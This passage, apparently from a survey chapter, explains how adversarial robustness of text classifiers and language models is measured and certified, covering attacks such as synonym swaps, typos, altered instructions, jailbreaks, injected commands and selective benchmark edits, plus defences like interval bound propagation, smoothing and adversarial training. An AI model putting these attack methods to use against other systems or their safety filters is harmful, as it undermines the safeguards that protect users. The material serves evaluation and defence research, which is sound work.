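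Maloyan defines a second stability measure, R_stab, for models that generate text. It compares the model's next-token probabilities under the original and edited prompts at each step of the same reference answer. The score is 1 minus the average difference for the worst permitted edit. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, since the model might only word the same answer differently. The thesis measures resistance to attack with a third quantity, 1 minus the expected damage from the most harmful attack.

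Stability does limit what an attacker can achieve. Let V be the chance that an attack produces an undesirable output, and β the chance that an unedited text does. For attacks that stay within the permitted edits, Maloyan proves that

V ≤ β + 1 − R_class(h)

For the spam filter, this gives 0.1 + 1 − 0.7 = 0.4, so at most 40% of the emails can get through, which agrees with the worst-case accuracy of 60%. The proof does not cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, because such attacks involve much more than small edits. The thesis gives only a formula fitted to data for these attacks.

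### What an attack can prove

Researchers usually can't calculate worst-case accuracy directly, because each text has too many permitted versions to test. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the median film review had 10³¹ permitted versions.

An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a spam filter catches 90 of 100 spam emails, and an attack finds valid edits that get 20 of those 90 through. Accuracy under attack is then 70%. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher, because the filter has failed on 30 emails, but it can be lower. Here it is 60%, because valid edits that the attack missed would get another 10 emails through.

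A weaker attack might find no damaging edits and leave accuracy under attack at 90%. This is still a correct upper bound, but it does not account for the 30 emails that have a damaging edit. Running several attacks and counting every text that at least one of them breaks gives a tighter bound. If one attack succeeds on 20 emails and another on 15, with 10 in common, together they succeed on 25, and the bound falls to 65%.

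Invalid edits can push reported accuracy under attack below the true worst-case value. If the first attack also "succeeds" on 15 of the 60 robust emails by deleting the advertisement, so that they are no longer spam, reported accuracy falls to 55%, although worst-case accuracy over valid edits is still 60%. If people check all 35 successes and reject those 15, the figure returns to 70% and is an upper bound again. The low accuracies under TextFooler in earlier sections are therefore not reliable upper bounds until somebody has checked the edits.

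Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how loose an attack's upper bound on robustness can be. They allowed at most three typos per text, and each letter could change to only one neighbouring key, so a computer could test every edited version. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 versions with one, two or three typos. The longest text in the test set had over 1.4 million.

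A normally trained character model classified 79.8% of unedited film reviews correctly and 36.5% under a HotFlip attack. When Huang and colleagues tried every permitted edit, the model's label stayed correct for only 10.3% of reviews. For one of their models, changing "seen" to "sern" switched a review's label from negative to positive, a case that HotFlip missed.

### Proving that no edit works

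Certification gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy by proving, for individual texts, that no permitted edit changes the model's correct prediction. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by calculating a range for every number inside the model, wide enough to cover all permitted versions of the text at once.

A toy classifier reads two words, each represented by a vector of two numbers. It adds the vectors, changes any negative number in the sum to 0, and subtracts the second number from the first. If the result is above 0, it labels the text "positive". The text is "great film", and the attacker may replace "great" with "superb" and "film" with "movie".

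| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "great" (3, −1) or "superb" (4, 1) | 3 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| "film" (1, 0) or "movie" (0, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Add the two words | 3 to 5 | −1 to 2 |
| Turn negative numbers into 0 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

The lowest possible result is 3 − 2 = 1 and the highest is 5 − 0 = 5. Since even the lowest is above 0, the classifier must label all four versions positive.

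The four versions actually give 4, 3, 4 and 2, so the true minimum is 2. IBP gives a lower bound of 1 because it combines the lowest first number, which requires "great movie", with the highest second number, which requires "superb movie". If the classifier needed a result above 1.5 to output "positive", all four versions would be classified as positive, but IBP couldn't prove it. A text without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

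These gaps grow from layer to layer, and for a normally trained network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained models to keep them narrow, by adding the highest loss that IBP allows to the normal training loss. These are the results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 long film reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
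|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Worst-case accuracy on these reviews must be between 74.2% and 75.0% for the IBP-trained model, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the model trained on random swaps.

IBP training took two to four times as long as normal training and lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. But certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

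The guarantee applies to a fixed list of substitutes, which Jia and colleagues based on the list used in the genetic attack. If the list contains a bad synonym, the model must keep its old answer to be certified, even where the substitution changes the correct answer. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that use words outside the list.

Deeper models are a bigger obstacle for IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) also describes IBP methods as unsuitable for character and subword models. That claim is too broad, since Huang and colleagues certified character models with IBP. Subword models are harder to certify because a substitute word may split into a different number of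 tokens.

### Voting over randomly edited copies

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly edited copies of a text and outputs the most common label, without analysing the model's internals. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a limited change to the original text can't change the output.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a pool of similar words. A word and its synonym have mostly the same pool, so swapping one for the other has little effect on which copies come up. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's pool that also belongs to the pool of one of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, each label's share of the votes can shift by at most

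q = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L)

for a text of L words. The correct label might lose that much and its closest rival gain as much, so the text gets a certificate if the gap between them is greater than 2q.

With two words and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. A vote of 90% to 10% has a gap of 0.80, which is above 2q (0.29), so the answer is safe. But if 20 words each have an overlap of 0.95, q rises to 0.64, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Long texts can still get certificates because many words have no synonyms and so have an overlap of 1.

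SAFER certified 87.35% of long film reviews with BERT, while ordinary BERT's accuracy fell to 20.1% under TextFooler. SAFER's guarantee covers only swaps from its own synonym table. On Amazon reviews, with a convolutional network, SAFER certified only 24.92%, compared with at most 14.00% for IBP methods.

Larger pools raise certified accuracy until the random copies lose too much of the original meaning. With a convolutional network on the film reviews, pools of up to 20 words gave 88.47% accuracy on unedited text and 65.58% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 gave 88.09% and 81.16%, and with pools of 1,000 both figures fell below 68%. SAFER finds pool members by following chains of synonyms, which can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked all neighbouring words in a 50,000-word vocabulary, over 19,000 ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent"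 and "terrible".

Smoothing also requires more computation for every answer, since the classifier has to process many copies. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%, because the votes come from a random sample. It covers only the voting system, so it doesn't protect an operator who runs the original BERT model without the vote.

### How far certificates reach now

Because smoothing needs only a model's answers, researchers can apply it to much larger models than IBP can handle. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing to certify large language models against changes to a few words, by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes its copies by deleting random tokens. Its certificates cover a limited number of insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so they don't depend on a synonym table.

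These methods still need a fixed set of labels to vote on and a limit on the edits. A language model that sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam" can meet both conditions, but a chatbot that writes free text usually meets neither. A paraphrase can also exceed a limit of a few edits while keeping the original meaning.

Certified accuracy is also hard to compare across papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on long film reviews, 7.2 points above its nearest competitor, but SAFER's own paper had reported 87.35%. The two papers presumably used different sets of permitted synonyms, models or test settings. Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which edits were permitted, just as an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's constraints.

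### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a simpler defence. The developer attacks the model during training, gives the edited texts their original labels, and trains on them. This requires no proof and works with any model, but it does not guarantee robustness.

In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 short film reviews from SST-2 and periodically replaced the reviews with versions that an attack had edited. The table shows accuracy under five attacks, with a column for each kind of training. The "Pruthi" attack misspells words by changing their inner letters, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

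| Attack used in the test | Normal training | Against DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | Against DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | Against TextFooler, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | 76.38% | 73.16% | 61.85% |
| DeepWordBug | 23.46% | 35.07% | 44.74% | 40.09% |
| TextFooler | 2.23% | 4.78% | 13.42% | 29.63% |
| Pruthi | 59.01% | 57.08% | 58.28% | 52.60% |
| HotFlip | 64.57% | 65.06% | 66.87% | 55.75% |
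| BAE | 25.51% | 27.63% | 32.77% | 39.36% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 77.30% to 61.85%. It also helped against DeepWordBug and BAE, but made the model less accurate than the original under the Pruthi and HotFlip attacks.

The last two results come from the drop in ordinary accuracy. Among reviews the model had classified correctly, HotFlip's success rate fell from 16.5% to 9.9%, and the Pruthi attack's fell from 23.7% to 15.0%. But the trained model made so many more errors before any attack that its accuracy under attack was still lower. Some of those errors may come from TextFooler edits that changed a review's sentiment, since training on them with the old label teaches the model the wrong answer.

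### Does it work for BERT?

Jin and colleagues found that training BERT on adversarial examples made it harder to fool with TextFooler. They ran TextFooler on BERT's training data, added the successful edits to that data, and trained a new model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on entailment pairs. TextFooler also had to change more words. Jin and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

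In the study that introduced TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues repeated the test on the film reviews and found no significant change in robustness. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers trained five BERT models on the original data and five on each set enlarged with these examples, using different random seeds. Robustness varied considerably between seeds, and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and happened to get a more robust one. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adversarial training.

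The repeated runs make the negative result more convincing, but both teams tested a weak form of adversarial training, in which they generated the examples once, against the original model. Training changes the model's weaknesses, so the old examples may no longer expose them.

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) generated new adversarial examples before every adversarial epoch. To make this practical, they designed A2T, an attack that ranks words with a single gradient calculation and checks similarity with a smaller encoder. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Yoo and Qi generated adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set and weighted the loss on these the same as the normal loss.

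Training BERT and RoBERTa this way reduced the success rate of the same attack by up to 70%. It also helped against a version of A2T that takes substitutes from a masked language model, and training on that version helped against the original. Yoo and Qi ran each experiment with three random seeds, so their results are less likely than Jin and colleagues' to come from a single lucky run. But both attacks use the same search and constraints, so this is a fairly weak test of whether training on one attack protects against others.

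Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained model on 1,000 texts that had fooled normally trained BERT. It correctly classified over 70% of those from long film reviews and Yelp, while normal BERT scored 0% because Yoo and Qi had selected its failures. This result is weaker than it looks because the test included no attack aimed at the A2T-trained model's own weaknesses.

In more recent results, adversarial training protected models unevenly. Ahmed and colleagues' adversarially trained Bangla classifiers resisted their own word-level attack almost completely, but BAE still fooled the classifiers more than half the time. The fact-checking model in the CheckThat! competition had also trained on adversarial examples, but TurQUaz's edits changed its answer on every text. About 62% of the edits preserved the meaning, so the model's worst-case accuracy on those texts was at most about 38%.

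### Attacks designed for the defence

All these gains are changes in an upper bound, so none of them proves that worst-case accuracy rose. Huang and colleagues could check this, because they had tested every permitted edit. These are their results for the character model of film reviews, with up to three typos:

| Training | Unedited | Under HotFlip | Under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
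| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Under HotFlip attacks, adversarial training raised accuracy by 38.4 points and was slightly better than IBP training. Testing every permitted edit showed a gain of only 15.5 points, and IBP training was far better. The adversarially trained model had mostly learned to resist the edits that HotFlip finds. With synonym swaps, where there were far fewer permitted edits, its accuracy was nearly the same on both tests, at 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under every edit.

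A defence can defeat an attack without making the model more robust. For example, a classifier might round its probabilities so that it always reports 100% for one label. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting them lowers the score, so its ranking would become useless and it would often fail. But the classifier would still give every text the same label as before, so its worst-case accuracy wouldn't change. An attack that uses only the labels would reveal this.

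In a fair test, the attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it. If the defence is a spellchecker, the attacker should query the spellchecker and classifier together, and look for typos that the spellchecker changes to the wrong word. If the developer trained the model against a fast attack, the attacker should also try a slower, more thorough one. Jia and colleagues note that the character models trained against HotFlip's quick search still failed under a search that used more computation.

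A certificate guarantees that no attack can succeed within a specified set of edits, so attackers can adapt only by going outside that set. If a model is certified against synonym swaps, for example, the obvious next step is to insert words.

### Whether testing is getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that large language models have made attacks and defences harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label. The attacker works within a stated set of edits, and a program can search that set for the worst case. Many attacks on language models are instead jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Harmful content has no formal definition, and the attacker can use any prompt.

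Jailbreak tests give a weaker upper bound on a model's robustness. Rando and colleagues point out that people writing jailbreaks by hand still beat automated searches, so a defender can't just run a strong adaptive attack. Scoring is also unreliable, because many tests count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the scorer can get a near-perfect result while missing the same cases as the scorer. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

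One reply is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that average-case security may be improving, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful content under some attack. The spam filter's 89.4% and 60% illustrate the same distinction. Their position is more moderate than the claim in their paper's title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

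Another reply is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and that real security was always hard to measure. Some also argue that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than adversarial examples, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer every input correctly. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output.

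A third reply is that layers of filters and monitoring may reduce failures enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that their complexity and secrecy prevent thorough testing. The lack of thorough testing matters less to a company that mainly wants to block common attacks than to one that must rule out a rare, very damaging failure.

Their objections apply much less to a language model that assigns one of a few labels when the attacker is limited to a stated set of edits. In that setting, attacks can still provide upper bounds on robustness, and smoothing can provide lower bounds. Rando and colleagues recommend such formal problems for scientific work, but accept that loosely defined attacks are worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear and immediate. They consider robustness to small, bounded edits necessary but not sufficient for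 security, and researchers still haven't achieved it for images after a decade of work.

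## Measuring robustness when the classifier is a large language model

A developer can use a general language model as a classifier by putting an instruction, such as "Label this review positive or negative", before the review. The model needs no training on labelled reviews, but several assumptions behind the usual robustness measures no longer hold.

An attacker can edit the instruction as well as the text being classified. Many services can answer the same request differently, so a label that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. A service may return only text, without the probabilities that most search methods rely on. The model may also give a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when the list has "joy" instead, and researchers then have to decide whether to count it as an error.

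### Reusing old adversarial examples

Attacking a large model directly takes many slow and expensive queries, so many studies use a fixed set of texts from earlier attacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the best-known set, AdvGLUE, from five tasks in GLUE, a standard benchmark of English understanding. They attacked three victims (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) and filtered the results in three steps:

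1. An edit made against one victim had to fool the other two as well.
2. Word-level edits could change at most 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, the researchers kept those with the highest BERTScore similarity to the originals.
3. Five people labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

About 90% of the edits failed the filters. On the entailment dataset MNLI, filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 61.5% to 1.6%. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that around 90% of edits changed the meaning or misled people. The first two steps removed 60% to 80% of the edits before anyone read them, and some of those may have been valid, such as an edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa. People then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest. The final test set has 4,978 items, including distracting additions and human-written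 examples that did not go through these filters.

A large version of BERT scored 33.7 on AdvGLUE, compared with 85.8 on ordinary GLUE, and did worse than guessing on every task. It did this badly partly because most of the texts the researchers chose had already fooled a similar model. AdvGLUE also leaves out the many texts for which no attack produced an edit that passed the filters. A score on it is therefore not the same as accuracy under attack on the original tasks.

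For a newer model, AdvGLUE measures only how well edits made against BERT and RoBERTa transfer. Because those edits weren't chosen to exploit the new model's own weaknesses, its worst-case accuracy may be far below its score. Its training data may also have included the public part of AdvGLUE.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE with edits from attacks such as TextBugger, TextFooler and SememePSO. Like AdvGLUE, it is a fixed set, so it has the same limitation.

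### What an accuracy drop measures

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used GLUE and AdvGLUE++ to test versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They measured robustness by the drop in accuracy:

accuracy drop = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ} − 1{f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ})

Here xᵢ is an original text, xᵢ′ is its edited version, and yᵢ is the correct label. Each bracketed condition equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if wrong, so the drop is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the edited texts.

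The drop in accuracy is a net figure, so texts the model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 texts correctly. After adversarial edits, it gets 25 of those 80 wrong but 5 of the other 20 right, which leaves 60 correct. Accuracy drops by 20 percentage points, while the attack success rate, the share of originally correct labels that the edits make wrong, is 25/80, or 31%.

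These are the drops for Llama 2, in percentage points. The base models were trained only to predict text, while the chat models were trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Film reviews | Duplicate questions | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Base, 13 billion | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| Chat, 7 billion | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Chat, 13 billion | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |

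Asante and colleagues conclude that chat models are generally more vulnerable because they follow instructions, and that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. But a model's accuracy can't drop much if it was already poor on the original texts. A model that guessed the sentiment of every review would score about 50% before and after the edits. The smallest base model's drop of 0.1 points could therefore reflect either robustness or poor performance on the unedited reviews.

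The same doubt applies to their finding that compressing a model often improves its robustness. One heavily compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter base model did slightly better on the edited reviews than on the originals, which is little evidence that it handled both well.

### Attacking the instruction

In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the instruction and left the texts to be classified unchanged. One altered instruction can cause errors on every text that follows it, much as a universal trigger does. Their benchmark was originally called PromptBench, which is now the name of a broader software library described in *PromptBench* (2023).

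The benchmark contains 4,788 altered instructions for eight tasks, including sentiment, entailment, translation and maths. Seven attacks produced them, among them TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. The main measure is relative:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score with altered instruction / score with original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the performance drop rate is 25%, whereas Asante and colleagues' measure would give 20 points.

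BERT-Attack lowered scores by an average of 33% and TextFooler by 31%. The two character-level attacks lowered them by 21% and 17%, and adding phrases such as "and true is true" lowered them by 11%. Including three worked examples with the instruction reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

The differences between models were larger. Scores fell by 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4's result isn't comparable with the others, because attacking it directly would have cost too much. Zhu and colleagues instead reused instructions that the attacks had altered to fool ChatGPT. Such instructions usually worked poorly on other models. For example, the ones that BERT-Attack made against ChatGPT lowered the scores of Flan-T5, a small Google model, by only 5%.

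The stated purpose of the attacks was to imitate users' typos and word choices, and in a human study at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable. But the word and character attacks searched for the most damaging changes, so the results overstate the harm from ordinary mistakes. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

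### Zero successes out of seven

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) uses the PromptBench software to compare BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5. These models have only 110 to 250 million parameters, although the paper calls them large language models.

| Model | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
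| BERT | TextFooler | 48% | 3% | 93.75% |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 35% | 35% | 0% |

Gidatkar and colleagues describe RoBERTa and Flan-T5 as remarkably resilient, but RoBERTa's 0% attack success rate comes from only seven attacked inputs. An attack with a one-in-three chance of success would still fail on all seven about 6% of the time. The paper also reports RoBERTa's accuracy before the attack as 35% in one table and 20% in another.

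The low starting accuracies are a bigger problem. BERT's 48% on film reviews with two possible labels is no better than guessing, while properly trained BERT models get over 90%. Attacking a model that isn't doing the task is a poor test of its robustness, so this comparison is weak evidence for ranking the three models.

### Separating an attack from chance

*JevAdvBench* is much more careful about chance and validity. It tests Jev, a model that returns a decision in a fixed format instead of free text. Depending on the question, the decision is a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. The benchmark has 862 questions about material such as support requests and posts awaiting moderation.

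For most of the twelve attack methods, a second language model proposes up to 24 edits at a time, then writes the next batch based on how far each edit moved Jev's decision. Successful character edits needed a median of 578 queries.

Long searches like this can easily produce false successes. Jev gave a wrong answer in 4 of 2,388 repeat calls on unmodified requests that it had previously answered correctly. If this noise floor of 0.17% were the same for every request, 578 queries would produce at least one wrong answer by chance about 60% of the time.

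The researchers therefore sent each final edit to Jev three more times and counted a success only if at least two answers were wrong. They also required Jev to answer the unedited question correctly in both calls before the search and in at least two of three calls after it.

Language models also reviewed the edits and removed those that changed the correct answer. The table shows how this affected the success rates of some attacks.

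| Edit | Success before review | Success after review |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the answer options | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Paraphrasing part of the text | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Swapping synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Changing characters | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Adding someone's opinion about the answer | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Adding irrelevant background | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Adding a flawed argument | 79.6% | 77.2% |
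| Adding a command to give a certain answer | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Classic edits had little effect, partly because the review removed so many of their apparent successes. The other reason is probably that a valid synonym or paraphrase gives the model no new reason to change its answer, while a flawed argument does. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to identify what a direct answer must provide. Jev correctly chose the limit at first. After the attack added an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose the balance with a confidence of at least 0.96.

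The compared edits differ in size, because the arguments and commands could be up to 180 words long. The validity review is also imperfect. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 52 edits that had fooled a model and agreed with the first stage of the review on only 75% of them. Across all twelve methods, the attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, or 32.3% if every edit that the review removed counts as a failed attack. Even the lower figure is far above the noise floor, but comparing it with the noise floor doesn't correct for invalid edits that the review missed.

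The results also show that a fixed test set can miss many successful attacks. On a sample of questions, the first edit proposed for each attack succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 43.2% after a full search. The edits made against Jev changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of correct decisions when they were tried on eight open models without further search. A search aimed at those models would probably have found more successful edits.

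Another useful control is to compare an attack's chosen edits with random edits at the same positions, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does for HotFlip's token swaps. Without this control, a drop in accuracy may be due to the amount of damage to the text rather than the attacker's choice of edit.

### When the labels aren't fixed

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for models that can invent labels or give several at once. It needs only the labels that the victim model returns:

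1. Ask the victim model to label 50 texts.
2. Turn each text and its labels into a vector, and sort the vectors into three clusters. Texts labelled "joy" and "happy" should usually land in the same cluster.
3. Train a small substitute classifier to predict the cluster. It has only three possible outputs, so ordinary attacks can work on it.
4. For each text to be attacked, swap in synonyms that push the substitute's prediction towards the cluster furthest from the text, then send the result to the victim model.

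With one attempt per text, the attack changed GPT-4.1's label on about half of the texts in each of two datasets, one labelled by emotion and the other containing film reviews rated on a five-point scale. With five attempts, it changed 75.2% of the labels in the emotion dataset and 80.7% in the film review dataset. GPT-4o was less vulnerable, and one attempt changed 40.8% of its emotion labels and 32.0% of its film review labels.

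These figures are hard to compare with ordinary success rates because any change of label counts as a success, even from "positive" to "very positive" for a film review or from "joy" to "happy" for an emotion. The paper also doesn't report how often the model changes its label when the same request is repeated, and chance changes become more likely with repeated attempts. If a model changed its label on 5% of identical requests, five attempts would produce at least one change about 23% of the time. The attack probably has a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

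For models that give several labels at once, the study measures the average share of the original labels that disappear:

success = 1 − average of (number of original labels that remain / number of original labels)

If a model outputs "joy", "surprise" and "love" before the edit and only "joy" after it, the score is 2/3. The measure doesn't count added labels, so a change from "joy" to "joy" and "anger" scores 0, although the new label could matter a great deal to whoever uses the output. With one attempt, the attack removed between 29% and 53% of the labels from the outputs of three BERT-type models.

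### Lowering one model's benchmark score

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that make one model fail while others still succeed. They used TextAttack to alter 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, without changing the answer options. They ran the models themselves, so the attack could read the probabilities each model assigned to A, B, C and D.

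They first tried BAE and DeepWordBug as they stood, then added a constraint that accepts an edit only if the target model gets the question wrong and the other models get it right. These are the models' scores under BAE:

| Model | Original questions | Edited against Qwen2, no extra constraint | Edited against Mistral, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 60% | 71% |
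| Mistral 7B | 59% | 51% | 46% |

Qwen2 fell from first place to second even without the constraint. With the constraint, an attack lowered Qwen2's score to 47%, below Mistral's 51%. DeepWordBug's typos generally did less damage than BAE's word changes.

The constraint also partly checks whether an edit is valid. If two other models still give the original answer, the edit is less likely to have changed which answer is correct, though those models might be reproducing an answer from their training data.

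Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a language model to write selective paraphrases. These lowered Qwen2.5's score from 81% to 71% and changed the other models' scores much less. Raising Qwen2.5's score was harder. It gained 5 points, but the edited questions were clearly worse for other models, and Llama lost 16 points.

Someone who controls the wording of a benchmark could change how models rank on it while keeping the answers the same. Others could detect this on a public benchmark by comparing the questions with the originals. An accidental bias is harder to notice, since any single wording may suit one model better than another. A lead of a few points is more convincing if it persists across several wordings of the same questions.

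### Model size and reasoning

Larger models usually handle these edits better, but not always. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 were typically more robust to altered instructions, with some exceptions. In the selective attacks, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 74% to 58%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version's score rose from 58% to 62%. The larger model was always the target, so we can't conclude from this that larger models are more fragile.

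Tests that apply the same kinds of edits to every model are fairer. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model from late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as the open models. Paraphrases did little harm and sometimes raised the open models' scores.

How much a perturbation lowers accuracy also depends on the task. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems by 13 points but hardly affected it on yes-or-no questions about a passage. This may be because a maths problem can depend on every word, while a passage often contains other clues. Adding harmless filler text made little difference to the models, so the damage came from corrupted words and not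 just from a longer input.

In the same study, keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more when it reasoned before answering. The average drop across four benchmarks was 14.7 points with reasoning on and about 9 points with it off, although accuracy on unedited questions was nearly identical in both modes. One possible explanation is that an early misreading carries through the later reasoning steps.

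Larger models can be better at recovering from errors in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupted the steps of a worked solution instead of the question. For one kind of corruption, robustness rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 in those with over 500 billion parameters. When the corruption added redundant steps, nearly all the models did well regardless of size. But these tests start with a correctly written question, so they don't show whether a larger model would recover from misreading a typo.

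*JevAdvBench* compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter decision model, one of which had extra training in reasoning, including reinforcement learning. The attacks changed a larger share of the reasoning version's correct decisions, by 2.6 percentage points. Commands added to the input caused the whole increase, while the classic edits caused no overall rise. The developers added reasoning and reinforcement learning together, so the comparison can't show which one made the model more likely to follow the commands. In another pair of models, reinforcement learning alone made no difference.
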